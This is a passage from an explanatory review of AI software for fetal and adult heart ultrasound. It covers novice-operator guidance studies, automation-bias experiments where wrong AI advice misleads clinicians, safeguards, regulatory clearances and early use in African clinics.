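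A second network, trained only on normal hearts, scored how far each three-dimensional heart model departed from normal. It separated normal from abnormal hearts with an AUC of 0.861, but with only six abnormal hearts, the confidence interval was wide, from 0.695 to 0.980. When 12 obstetricians used the heart models, their accuracy rose slightly, from 77.9% to 80.8%.

The operator also had to find the fetal heart and sweep along it in the right direction, so these were not blind sweeps. An untrained person lacks much of the skill needed to scan because they can't do these things. The study suggests that short sweeps can help doctors with recognition errors, but it provides no evidence that an untrained operator could record the sweeps.

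### Nurses and adult hearts

Finding defects still requires someone to capture particular views, so live guidance may be more relevant to the anomaly scan. The fetal guidance models have mostly been tested on recordings, but companies have tested similar software on adult hearts with nurses who had never used ultrasound.

In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised Caption Guidance, the first software it had allowed to guide users in real time as they capture medical images. The software tells the operator how to move the probe, shows an image-quality meter and records a clip automatically when the picture is good enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) summarises the main study behind the decision. Eight nurses scanned 240 patients at two American hospitals, aiming for ten views of each heart. Experts judged 98.8% of the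 scans adequate for assessing the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and for seeing fluid around the heart. They judged only 57.5% adequate for assessing the size of the inferior vena cava, the large vein that enters the heart from below.

Elnaeem points out that the study measured whether the images were adequate, not whether patients got the right diagnosis. A specialist still had to interpret the images.

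In a newer study with nearly the same design, *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) tested HeartFocus, software made by the French company DESKi. Four nurses in Bordeaux and four in New York each trained for half a day and practiced on up to nine patients, then scanned 30 patients. An expert scanned the same 240 patients without AI. Five cardiologists judged both sets of scans without knowing who had made them.

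Every one of the nurses' scans was adequate for the four main questions, which concerned the size of both ventricles, the function of the left one and fluid around the heart. The nurses did less well on some individual views:

| View or structure | Nurses with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Long-axis view from beside the breastbone | 97.5% | 100% |
| Four-chamber view from the tip of the heart | 96.2% | 100% |
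| Two-chamber view from the tip of the heart | 82.5% | 98.3% |
| View of the inferior vena cava | 77.5% | 98.3% |
| Size of the inferior vena cava, judged from the whole scan | 78.3% | 98.3% |

The study had no group of nurses scanning without AI, so it can't show how much of this success was due to the software. Half a day of teaching and nine practice patients may account for some of it. Lenning and colleagues did compare novices scanning with and without AI, and AI did not significantly improve the planes they obtained. DESKi funded the study by Trost and colleagues and employs four of its authors.

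The software recorded 67% of the nurses' clips automatically, and 99.7% of these were of diagnostic quality. When it couldn't get a good enough clip, the nurse could save the best one so far, and 94% of those were adequate. Nurses recorded the remaining 11% by hand, and only 40.5% of these were adequate. Manual clips made up about 160 of the 194 poor ones. A clinic could treat a manual recording as a warning and have someone check the clip.

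### The same kind of guidance in rural Australia

In *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, Wright, Soh and colleagues (2026) tested Caption Health's guidance software in two rural towns and four remote communities in Australia. Six nurses, two doctors and two Aboriginal health workers scanned 181 people who had symptoms or signs of possible heart disease. None of the ten had scanned a heart before. They took online modules, had one day of hands-on training and could ask for feedback by video afterwards.

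The operators obtained diagnostic images from beside the breastbone in 131 people (72%) and from the tip of the heart in 99 (55%). The summary at the end of the paper gives 78% and 52%, but the counts support 72% and 55%. Only 81 people (45%) had adequate images from both positions. Wright and colleagues conclude that the method suits occasional use where no sonographer is available, but not the routine transfer of scanning to other staff.

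Their review of earlier studies helps explain the gap between these results and the hospital results. The table shows the share of images that were good enough in four of those studies, along with the results of Trost and colleagues.

| Operators | Training | Long-axis view | Four-chamber view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 nurses (Trost and colleagues) | Half a day, up to 9 practice scans | 98% | 96% |
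| 6 nurses and 3 residents | 8 hours of lectures, 8 practice scans | 86% | 94% |
| 36 novices looking for rheumatic heart disease | Under 5 hours | 81% | 74% |
| 19 medical students | 2.5 hours online; 10 also had 2 hours of practice | 58% | 86% |
| 42 operators in neurology intensive care | 10 minutes | 51% | Not given |

Less training generally goes with worse images, but the studies also differ in other ways. Patients in intensive care are harder to scan, and the software varied between studies. Training also can't explain everything, because the Australian operators had at least as much training as the nurses in Bordeaux and New York. The Australians worked outside cardiology departments, with no sonographer nearby. They averaged 18 study scans each, and some did far fewer, while the hospital nurses each did 30.

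The Australian operators may have improved with practice. The odds of a complete scan were 2.86 times as high from an operator's eleventh scan onwards as in the first ten. For example, if 30% of the early scans were complete, about 55% of the later ones would be. Operators who did 20 or more scans also had better results, as did doctors.

These three findings may all reflect the same effect. The two doctors did 110 of the 181 scans, so most of the later scans were probably theirs, and they may have been better from the start. When Wright and colleagues allowed for differences between individual operators, people who had done more scans no longer did better (odds ratio 0.71, confidence interval 0.48 to 1.06), and neither did doctors. The researchers treat this analysis as exploratory because experience and profession overlapped heavily. Ten operators are too few to separate the effect of practice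 from differences in talent.

In another study in their review, a coordinator learned to scan with a handheld device over two weeks, and the improvement levelled off between 40 and 60 scans. This result comes from one person, but it fits with the trial by Lei and colleagues, in which trainees in prenatal scanning benefited from AI only after at least 40 practice scans. Few people in a remote clinic would reach that number quickly.

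### What carries over to a moving fetus

The adult heart studies show that people with a few hours' training can follow instructions from software well enough to obtain usable pictures, at least in a teaching hospital. That skill is not specific to the heart. Automatic recording would probably help in prenatal scanning too. Quality would probably also drop outside hospitals, as it did in the adult studies, so a prenatal tool that works well in a university clinic might do much worse in a village.

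The heart lies behind the same ribs in nearly every adult, so the software can show a picture of where to put the probe. HeartFocus begins its live guidance only once it has detected anatomical landmarks. In pregnancy there is no fixed place to start. A blind sweep could help by showing which way the fetus is lying, and the guidance could then direct the operator to the chest. An adult can be asked to roll onto one side or hold a breath, but a fetus might turn over after the sweep, and the operator would have to repeat it.

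The adult results also benefit from overlap between the views. The left ventricle appears in most of the ten, so a nurse who fails to get one view can still show it in another. Every scan could therefore be adequate for judging the ventricle even though about 10% of the individual views were not. But the scans relied mainly on one view to show the inferior vena cava, and the share of scans that were adequate for judging it (78.3%) was almost the same as the share in which the nurse got that view (77.5%).

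Like the vena cava and unlike the ventricle, many fetal defects show in only one view. A cleft lip, for example, shows only in the view of the lips. If an untrained operator obtained each of 13 planes in 90% of scans, and the failures were independent, only 25% of scans would include all 13. The true figure would be higher because failures tend to cluster in the same difficult patients, but a high success rate for each view can still leave many anomaly scans incomplete.

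The adult studies also do not show how well guidance works on a malformed heart. The software worked in the study by Trost and colleagues, where about 70% of the patients had a known cardiac abnormality, but these were mostly problems such as blocked arteries, worn valves and irregular rhythms, which leave the chambers and vessels in their usual places. Only one of the 240 patients had a recorded diagnosis of congenital heart disease. In a fetus with transposition, the landmarks that the software uses for guidance may be out of place, and the operator has no experience to rely on instead.

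## Experiments on what happens when the AI is wrong

Untrained operators are the least able to notice software mistakes, but experienced operators can miss them too. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), research in settings such as aviation has found that people overlook problems an automated system fails to flag and act on its wrong advice.

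### How a tool could mask an error

A tool could wrongly approve a picture of the head in which the cavum septi pellucidi is missing, and the operator could then move on. If the cavum is missing because the slice was in the wrong place, the measurement may be wrong. If it is missing because the brain is malformed, the operator could overlook the defect.

A completed checklist, like a full set of progress bars in PROMETHEUS, can also lead the operator to stop looking, even if there is a defect outside the listed planes. *Artificial Intelligence as an Add‐On Instrument in Fetal Ultrasound* notes that software that tracks the completeness of a fetal scan is already on sale.

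Software that offers diagnoses can also label an abnormal heart as normal. Researchers have tested the effect of wrong AI diagnoses in fetal ultrasound, but not of wrongly approved planes or wrongly completed checklists. In an October 2026 review, Elnaeem found no experiment that gave sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning.

The adult heart study by Lenning and colleagues comes closest to testing what happens when the software approves a bad plane, because participants saw the software's grades and decided when they had the best view they could get. Most of the novices' AI-assisted clips showed the wrong plane, but the paper doesn't report how the software graded them. The software may have approved wrong planes, or the novices may have given up despite low grades. Lenning and colleagues suspect that the grades made people search longer, which is the opposite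 of stopping too early.

### Ten clinicians and one heart defect

The group behind PROMETHEUS ran the most detailed experiment on wrong diagnoses. In *Interaction between clinicians and artificial intelligence to detect fetal atrioventricular septal defects*, Day, Matthew and colleagues (2024) studied a hole in the centre of the heart that shows in the four-chamber view. They built a network from 121,130 images of 173 fetal hearts, then took 500 images that it had not trained on, from only 36 fetuses. Half the images showed normal hearts and half showed the defect.

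The ten clinicians all worked at a specialist fetal heart unit. Two were consultants, five were sonographers with 5 to 25 years' experience of fetal ultrasound, and three were trainee doctors with less than a year in fetal cardiology. Each classified every image four times, in random order, under different conditions:

1. the image alone;
2. the image with the AI's verdict, "normal" or the name of the defect;
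3. the image with the verdict and a percentage showing the AI's confidence;
4. the image with the verdict, the confidence and a heat map of the areas that most influenced the verdict.

The experiment produced 20,000 classifications. The clinicians knew that half the images showed the defect. They also knew the AI's accuracy, which was 79.8% on its own.

| What the clinicians saw | Correct on all images | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
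|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 84.4% | 86.5% | 76.1% |
| With verdict | 86.5% | 90.8% | 69.3% |
| With verdict and confidence | 85.0% | 90.1% | 64.9% |
| With verdict, confidence and heat map | 85.8% | 90.7% | 64.4% |

(The 64.4% is probably a misprint for 66.4%. Its confidence interval runs from 63.4% to 69.3%, and the sensitivity and specificity printed beside it also imply 66.4%.)

The AI's verdict improved the clinicians' overall accuracy even though the AI was less accurate than they were. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy, and more so when they could see the AI's confidence or a heat map. Day and colleagues had expected this extra information to help clinicians recognise when to overrule the AI.

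One possible reason is that neural networks tend to be overconfident. The researchers tried to correct this with temperature scaling, which divides the network's scores by a constant before turning them into percentages. For example, scores of 3 and 0 give a confidence of 95%, but dividing both by 2 lowers it to 82% without changing the verdict. The researchers say the scaling only partly solves the problem. The heat maps could also mislead, because they often highlighted the centre of the heart, where a clinician would look for this defect, even when the verdict was wrong.

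These results are less certain than the significance tests suggest. The tests assumed that the classifications were independent, but they came from ten people looking at repeated images of 36 hearts. The AI was wrong on about 101 images, and many of those may have come from a few unusual fetuses.

### The less experienced clinicians

The three trainees were right on 77.7% of images when unaided and 81.0% when they saw the AI's verdict. All of the improvement came from finding more defects. They recognised 73.1% of the abnormal hearts without help and 80.1% with the verdict, while the share of normal hearts they correctly identified as normal stayed at about 82%. Their accuracy was 79.7% when they also saw the confidence score and 81.4% when the heat map was added as well, neither significantly different from the verdict alone. The seven experienced clinicians improved from 87.3% to 88.8%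 with the verdict.

The paper's tables don't split the trainees' results by whether the AI's advice was correct, so their average could include a large loss of accuracy when the AI was wrong. If wrong advice had lowered their accuracy by 20 percentage points, correct advice would have needed to raise it by only about 9 points to produce the same overall improvement. The trainees were also only about as accurate with the AI's verdict as the AI was alone.

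### How accurate the AI has to be

The experiment gives a rough break-even point. Correct advice raised the clinicians' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 6.8. If the AI is right in a proportion *p* of cases, the gains and losses balance when

4.3 × p = 6.8 × (1 − p),

which gives p = 6.8 ÷ 11.1, or about 61%. The AI in the experiment was comfortably above this. With the confidence score on screen, correct advice added only 3.6 points and wrong advice cost 11.2, so the break-even point rises to 76%, not far below the AI's actual accuracy.

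The overall average does not show the harm in difficult cases. Even without advice, the clinicians did worse on the images that the AI got wrong (76.1%) than on the others (86.5%), so wrong advice tended to come when they most needed help. Out of 1,000 images of abnormal hearts, clinicians who saw the AI's verdict would recognise about 48 more of those that the AI classified correctly, and about 9 fewer of those that it called normal. Those 9 are masked errors, because clinicians would have recognised the defects without the AI.

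The break-even point also depends on how many of the hearts are normal:

| Images | AI accuracy | Gain from correct advice | Loss from wrong advice | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts with the defect | 87% | 5.5 points | 6.9 points | 56% |
| Normal hearts | 73% | 2.9 points | 6.8 points | 70% |

In routine screening, nearly all hearts are normal, so the break-even point for overall accuracy would be close to 70%. The AI's accuracy on normal hearts was barely above that, and the share of normal hearts that clinicians judged normal rose only from 86.1% to 86.4%. The calculation also counts a false alarm as equal to a missed defect, although the consequences are very different.

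The 61% may not apply to other people or tasks either. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment with radiographs, correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points across all participants and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8, so the break-even point was 26%. Students gained about as much from correct feedback (13.0 points) but lost twice as much from wrong feedback (9.6 points), so the software would have to be right more often, 42% of the time, for them to break even.

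Better software could increase the harm from each mistake. A clinician who knows that the AI is right 98% of the time may stop checking it and so follow nearly all of its errors. The AI would make far fewer errors, but the 6.8-point loss would no longer apply.

### Two tests of commercial software

Newer studies have used more accurate software and more realistic material. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Software to Aid in the Identification of Ultrasound* (2025), seven obstetrician-gynaecologists and seven specialists in high-risk pregnancy reviewed 200 recorded fetal heart examinations from 11 centres, with and without AI. Half the examinations showed at least one of eight signs of a heart defect.

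| Result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for any suspicious sign | 78.2% | 93.5% |
| Specificity | 75.9% | 97.0% |
| AUC | 0.825 | 0.974 |
| Reading time | 274 seconds | 226 seconds |
| Confidence score | 3.90 | 4.63 |

AuntMinnie's *AI assistance improves CHD detection on prenatal ultrasound* reports that doctors with less than three years' experience benefited most, as their AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.98.

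These gains are much larger than those in the ten-clinician experiment, but the published summary gives no separate results for examinations in which the AI was wrong. There may have been too few to analyse. *Artificial Intelligence for the detection of fetal ultrasound findings* (Zelop, Lam-Rachlin and colleagues, 2025) found that the software was highly accurate on its own. If it was wrong in 2% of the 200 examinations, each doctor saw only four mistakes. The researchers also excluded examinations without interpretable views of the four chambers and both outflow tracts, so the study can't show how doctors respond when a bad plane misleads the software. An earlier conference version, *AI Significantly Improves Detection of Prenatal Ultrasounds Suspicious for Major Congenital Heart* (Lam-Rachlin, Punn and colleagues, 2025), has four authors who are employed by BrightHeart, which makes the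 software.

*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026), which tested another product, Sonio Suspect, did look at the AI's mistakes. Thirteen American doctors reviewed 750 still images twice, at least four weeks apart. A third of the images showed one of eight abnormal findings in the brain, heart or abdomen. The doctors' sensitivity rose from 54.2% without AI to 88.5% with it, and their specificity rose from 80.7% to 87.9%.

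The AI disagreed with the expert panel in 12% of cases. When it missed a finding, the doctors also missed it 70% of the time. When it raised a false alarm, they agreed 76% of the time. These figures don't show how often the AI changed a doctor's mind, because Morisset and colleagues don't report how the doctors judged the same images without it. Unaided doctors missed 46% of findings overall, so they would probably also have missed many of those the AI missed.

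The false alarms are stronger evidence of automation bias. Doctors reportedly accepted 76% of the AI's false alarms, whereas without AI they wrongly reported a finding about 19% of the time. Harder images may explain some of that gap, but the AI probably caused part of it. The paper's percentages are not fully reliable, however. Missed findings and false alarms add up to only 90% of the AI's errors, while the shares of false alarms that doctors accepted (76%) and rejected (30%) add up to 106%. Sonio also employs some of the authors.

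### Experience and wrong advice

Studies in other kinds of imaging suggest that inexperienced people are easier to mislead. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

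| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are not comparable with the 6.8 points in the fetal heart experiment, because they compare wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice. The fetal heart gap between correct and wrong advice was 21.5 points, and about half of it existed before the clinicians saw any advice. According to Elnaeem, radiologists in the mammography experiment also accepted wrong suggestions more readily when these made a lesion seem harmless. A similar tendency in prenatal scanning would make false reassurance especially hard to catch.

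*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans, also found that false alarms affected inexperienced doctors most. They rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI showed a false alarm. The very experienced doctors rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both conditions.

### When the operator also makes the picture

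*Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (Edström, Makouei and colleagues, 2025) reports a live experiment that included complete beginners, though it concerned the thyroid gland in the neck. Twenty people scanned the same five patients. Eight were medical students, three were junior doctors and nine were senior trainees who used ultrasound regularly. Each person assessed a lump, chose a picture for the AI to analyse, then assessed the lump again.

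The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who took the image, although the patients and machines were the same. Only one lump was cancerous, and the AI recognised it in 15% of scans. Using the AI did not make the operators' biopsy recommendations more accurate overall. The operators changed 11 recommendations after seeing the AI's answer, 4 from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than half the time, so it doesn't show that the AI did net harm.

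The students and junior doctors made 10 of the 11 changes, though they did only about 55 of the 100 scans. This fits the other evidence that less experienced people are easier to sway. The students' accuracy fell from 74% to 67%, but the difference was not significant. Five patients are also too few to represent ordinary practice.

The thyroid study also shows why results from stored images may not carry over to live scanning. In the ten-clinician experiment, every image was a high-quality four-chamber view that someone else had obtained. A live operator's technique affects both the picture and the AI's answer, so one mistake with the probe can make both the operator and the AI wrong. Elnaeem notes that live operators can look again, which may protect them from wrong advice, but they also work under more time pressure.

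Wrong advice about planes may also have different consequences from a wrong diagnosis. If the AI labels a clear picture of an abnormal heart as normal, another person may still notice the defect in the picture. If the AI approves the wrong plane and the operator stops searching, nobody may record the right one. Wrong directions for moving the probe could be easier to notice, because the picture should improve when the operator follows good directions. Researchers could test these possibilities by having beginners scan a simulator with software programmed to approve some bad planes.

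### The claim that PROMETHEUS was reassuring

In PROMETHEUS, Day and colleagues wrote that they had addressed the risk that automation bias would make sonographers inattentive to anomalies, and that their findings were "reassuring on this front". Sonographers detected heart defects about as well with AI as without it, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial fall in detection with AI.

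Even severe automation bias might have had little effect on the results. Suppose the software wrongly made the heart views look adequate in about 10% of the 26 affected fetuses, or two or three of them, and the sonographers missed all of those defects. They would have found about two of them without AI, so sensitivity would have fallen by about 8 percentage points. The trial's confidence interval included falls of up to 19 percentage points.

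The design was also poorly suited to detecting automation bias. Sonographers had no wrong diagnosis to follow, and the researchers did not introduce mistakes to see whether sonographers noticed them. Each sonographer did at most three scans, which left little time to get used to trusting the tool, and they had reason to be careful because they expected abnormalities.

The software made mistakes on its own, since experts later rejected almost half the pictures saved with it. The researchers could have checked whether sonographers missed more defects when the saved heart pictures were poor, but they didn't report such a comparison. They would have learned little from it anyway, because sonographers in the AI group missed only five defects.

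### Withholding an answer on poor pictures

Diagnostic software can reject poor pictures instead of analysing them, as some blind-sweep software does. *Validation of an AI Software for Major CHD Screening* (Lam-Rachlin, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that BrightHeart's software first checks for at least two seconds of the four-chamber view and of each outflow view. At the American centre in that study, 77% of scans were complete enough at first, rising to more than 90% by the fourth month (Contemporary OB/GYN, 2026). The sonographers may have learned to record fuller clips because the software rejected incomplete ones.

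Sonio Suspect withholds an answer less often. It can report that it could not analyse whether the heart or stomach is on the correct side, but for the other six findings it always outputs "suspected" or "not suspected". A user could easily take "not suspected" on a blurred image of the great vessels as reassurance.

Even on good four-chamber views, the AI in the ten-clinician experiment was wrong about a fifth of the time. A minimum confidence score might block some of those errors, but only if the AI's scores are lower when it is wrong. Day and colleagues suggest replacing percentages with simple advice to trust the AI, distrust it or be cautious, but they have not tested this.

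### Making the operator check first

Another safeguard is to ask the operator to confirm each required structure before the software shows its assessment. For the head plane, the operator might have to point to the thalami and the cavum. A beginner could still point to the wrong structure, but the software could compare the operator's choice with its own and flag any disagreement.

If the operator had to check four structures in each of 13 planes, at five seconds per structure, each scan would take more than four extra minutes. That is almost half the time that AI saved in PROMETHEUS.

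The evidence for having clinicians judge an image before seeing the AI's answer is limited. In the trial of fetal brain images, doctors were slightly more accurate but slower when they judged first than when they saw the AI's answer from the start. The thyroid operators also recorded their own judgement first, but some still changed correct answers to wrong ones. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends saving the clinician's first decision, the AI's answer and the final decision, so that a hospital can count harmful changes as well as helpful ones.

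Explanations from the AI are a less dependable safeguard. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate fetal age from pictures of the head without measuring anything. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with the AI's estimate and 14.3 days when the AI also showed similar pictures from its training data. The last improvement was not statistically significant, and four of the ten did worse with the explanations than without them.

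The researchers measured how far people moved towards the AI's estimate:

weight of advice = (first estimate − revised estimate) ÷ (first estimate − AI's estimate).

A clinician who first says 20 weeks, sees an AI estimate of 24 and changes to 23 has moved three quarters of the way towards the AI's estimate, which is a weight of 0.75. The average weight was 0.65 with the estimate alone and 0.71 with explanations. This difference was not significant, although the clinicians became slightly more confident with explanations. Two of the ten clinicians agreed with the AI on every image, while others trusted it too little. With explanations, clinicians ignored an AI estimate that was better than their own about twice as often as they followed a worse one. A safeguard that made all clinicians more sceptical could therefore reduce accuracy.

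### Asking a second person

A second reviewer can catch errors that the operator and the AI both missed, and works best if they look at the images before seeing the AI's answer. In the ten-clinician experiment, when the AI called an abnormal heart normal and displayed its confidence, clinicians missed the defect 41% of the time, compared with 28% for the same images without AI advice. If two clinicians' errors were independent, both would miss about 17% of these defects when both saw the AI's answer, and about 12% when only the first did. Both figures would probably be higher in practice, because the same subtle defects are difficult for everyone.

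Hospitals can't afford to have an expert review every scan. *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Huh and Park, 2026) discusses sending cases to an expert when the AI has low confidence. This saves time but misses the mistakes the AI makes with high confidence, so a hospital would also need to review a random sample of the scans that weren't sent to an expert.

If an expert reviews the pictures before the woman leaves the clinic, the operator can try again for a missing view without asking her to come back another day.

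## What is known from use in clinics

Hospitals can buy software that recognises standard planes, checks their quality or dates a pregnancy from blind sweeps. Regulators have authorised these products mostly based on tests with stored images, and there is little published evidence on how they affect care.

### What regulators have authorised

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most of this software through a route called 510(k), which requires the maker to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, but not that patients do better with it.

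Sonio Detect detects planes and gives feedback on quality. It highlights a view in yellow if the plane or a required structure seems to be missing, and the user can overrule it. The FDA (2026) cleared the third version in March 2026, for 14 first-trimester views and 40 later ones. The FDA (2025) cleared BioticsAI, a similar product, in December 2025 by comparing it with the second version of Sonio Detect. DeepEcho, which the FDA (2025) cleared in May 2025, recognises views and takes measurements. The newest tool for blind sweeps is the Butterfly Gestational Age Tool, which the FDA (2026) cleared in March 2026.

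The table compares these four products. Some details of the tests come from summaries by Innolitics, the regulatory consultancy that handled BioticsAI's application.

| Tool | Use | Intended users | Published test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonio Detect v3 | Planes and quality, 11 to 41 weeks | Sonographers, obstetricians, fetal specialists | 22,496 stored images |
| BioticsAI | Planes and quality, 18 to 39 weeks | Sonographers, obstetricians, fetal specialists | 11,186 stored images from 296 women |
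| DeepEcho | Planes and measurements, 14 to 41 weeks | Qualified healthcare professionals | Sensitivity of 87 to 98% for recognising views |
| Butterfly Gestational Age Tool | Dating from sweeps, 16 to 37 weeks | Qualified and trained healthcare professionals | 111 women scanned by 13 doctors and sonographers |

None of the four is cleared for untrained operators, and none gives directions for moving the probe to a standard plane. Sonio stated in its application that a clinical study was unnecessary.

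GE HealthCare builds a rival tool, SonoLyst, into its ultrasound machines. SonoLyst saves views during the scan and compares them with standard criteria. GE HealthCare advertises time savings of up to 40% on routine second-trimester scans. The accuracy tests submitted to the FDA compared the software's output with labels from a panel of sonographers, according to Innolitics, so they don't show whether sonographers scan better with it.

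Published figures for Sonio Detect give some idea of how often it might mask an error. When a heart structure was missing from a second- or third-trimester image, the software wrongly reported it as present about 4% of the time. For brain structures the rate was 5%, and for the palate in profile views it was 20%.

A user who checks only BioticsAI's list of planes could overlook the outflow views, on which the Dutch sonographers did worst. The software picks the best image for each of 13 planes, but the four-chamber view is the only heart view among them. It groups the outflow views under a general label for the chest, which any one of five heart views can satisfy. It also looks for the outflow vessels as separate structures, so it may still flag them as missing.

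Comparable evidence is harder to find in Europe. In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies certify most software of this kind, and they don't have to publish a summary of the tests. Britain accepts products certified this way. According to Elnaeem, the EU's AI Act classifies most AI in medical devices as high-risk and explicitly requires human oversight of it.

### One sweep tool on two continents

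The Butterfly tool comes from the researchers who tested untrained operators in Zambia and North Carolina. UNC School of Medicine's *UNC innovation in AI enabled ultrasound receives FDA clearance* (2026) names Stringer, Pokaprakarn and Prieto as the tool's inventors and reports that the university licensed it to Butterfly Network, which makes the handheld probe. The operator first measures the height of the uterus, which determines the number of sweeps, then follows an animation for each one.

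The American clearance is much narrower than that research might suggest. The FDA says the estimated age is "not intended to be used for prenatal management and/or delivery planning". Those are the main reasons for dating a pregnancy, so an American clinic would need to date the pregnancy by another method before acting on the result.

The test used for the clearance included no untrained operators, and 94 of the 111 women were scanned at Butterfly's own offices. The tool's estimates of gestational age were about as scattered as those from ordinary biometry when both were compared with dating from the woman's last period. But in nearly the same group of women, estimates from Butterfly's newer probe averaged roughly two to four days lower than those from its older one, so a clinic should avoid switching probes between visits.

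Clinicians in Malawi and Uganda were using Butterfly's AI gestational age tool before clinicians in the United States could, according to AuntMinnie's *Butterfly releases AI-based gestational age POCUS app*. Butterfly said that the ultrasound sweeps required no image interpretation or provider training, which would make the tool suitable for midwives. However, the novice operators in the original study had a day of training.

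### What African health workers expected

Della Ripa and colleagues interviewed 41 people about how AI might change portable ultrasound in poorer countries. The interviewees included 18 midwives, as well as doctors, researchers, funders and policymakers. Most lived in or came from African countries such as Kenya, Uganda and Zambia. Of the 40 who completed a survey beforehand, only three said they worked mainly in implementation, policy or government.

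During the interviews, the researchers described a handheld device that would guide the user through six blind sweeps. It would then report the age, number and position of the fetuses, where the placenta lay and how much fluid there was. Participants' opinions were about this imagined device, not one they had used. The survey asked them to compare portable ultrasound with and without AI:

| Statement | Agreed about standard portable ultrasound | Agreed about ultrasound with AI |
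|---|---|---|
| It could improve attendance at antenatal clinics | 75% | 65% |
| It could increase trust between providers and women | 82.5% | 60% |
| It could make providers more confident in their decisions | 85% | 70% |
| It could improve appropriate referrals | 85% | 72.5% |
| It requires intensive training | 67.5% | 42.5% |

Respondents may have expected less of AI partly because it was unfamiliar, since they were also more often uncertain about it. Midwives in the interviews were often enthusiastic. One, whose clinic managed five to eight standard scans at a time, thought AI would let midwives scan almost every woman.

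Survey participants also rated the importance of different checks. Checking for a heartbeat ranked highest, with 87.5% calling it very important, followed by detecting multiple pregnancies and locating the placenta (85% each). Only 70% said the same of estimating gestational age, which is the function of sweep software with the best evidence, and 57.5% said so of detecting congenital anomalies. Some participants worried about detecting anomalies in places where nobody could treat them or counsel the parents.

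Their other worries were mostly practical. One midwife expected women to ask how she could call everything fine when she hadn't looked for the baby's head. A researcher described families paying to travel 70 km to a hospital because of a false alarm. An obstetrician asked who would be to blame if a doctor delivered a baby early because of a false reading of distress. Others feared that midwives would drop more useful work to make time for scanning, or that foreign companies would keep patients' data.

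Della Ripa and colleagues recruited participants through professional networks and published research, and heard from few sonographers or radiologists. They didn't interview pregnant women, so the figures on trust are providers' guesses about how women would react.

### Early use in Sierra Leone and Kenya

Kumari and Meena describe a study by Sesay and colleagues in which 81 providers at seven health facilities in Sierra Leone performed 2,315 sweep scans with a smartphone-based device. The sweeps were good enough for remote or AI analysis 83.8% of the time. Quality depended on the provider's skill and on the use of tutorial videos, which suggests that operators still matter even when they don't have to find a specific imaging plane. Providers and women accepted the device well, but unreliable infrastructure and supplies hindered its use. The study did not measure effects on health.

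In western Kenya, nurses are scanning women with handheld point-of-care ultrasound (POCUS) machines under a programme run by AMPATH, a partnership between Moi University, the public health system and foreign universities. The Gates Foundation's *How POCUS is changing pregnancy care in Kenya*, published in October 2026, describes one patient. A nurse at Nasusi Health Centre suspected twins after feeling the woman's abdomen. The scan confirmed twins and showed that one was breech, so the nurse referred the woman to a better-equipped hospital. The woman later had two healthy boys by planned caesarean.

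In its account of the case, the foundation credits the nurse's judgement and the live picture, not AI. Software that reports the number and position of fetuses could help a less skilled operator reach the same conclusion, but this case doesn't test that. The outcome also depended on a trained nurse and a hospital that could take the referral.

Staff in the programme have noticed women coming earlier for antenatal care and keeping more of their appointments, but these impressions have not been compared with what happens in clinics that lack the machines. Clinics could test them with records they probably already keep, such as the date of each woman's first visit and whether staff knew about twins before labour. The Gates Foundation, which also supported the Butterfly tool, helps to fund the programme, as do the drug companies Novartis, Eli Lilly and MSD.

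### A complaint about mislabelled body parts

In June 2025, the FDA received a complaint that Sonio Detect "wrongly labels fetal structures and associates them with the wrong body parts". Reuters reported the complaint in its February 2026 investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. (A caption in the article dates the complaint to 2022, but the main text gives 2025.) The complaint doesn't mention patient harm. Samsung Medison, which owns the software, replied that the complaint "does not indicate any safety issue" and that the FDA had not asked Sonio to do anything.

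A complaint like this shows only that somebody reported a problem. Patients, consumers, hospitals and manufacturers can all file reports, and the contents may be unverified or biased, according to FDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview*. FDA's guide to the database, *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE)*, states that a report is not in itself evidence that the device caused the event. The reports also can't show how often a problem occurs, because many problems go unreported and nobody knows how often each device is used, according to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*.

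Some mislabelling is expected. In Sonio's own tests of the third version, the software correctly recognised 90.1% of the later views, so it would fail to recognise about four in a scan with 40 such views. The complaint doesn't include the number of errors the user saw, so it can't show whether the software did worse in use than in testing.

The small number of complaints isn't evidence of safety. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products, and at least 115 of those reports mentioned software, algorithms or programming. A masked error is much less likely to be reported than an easily noticed one, such as a wrong label on a clear picture, since even the doctors who diagnose the baby months later may not know that the hospital used AI.
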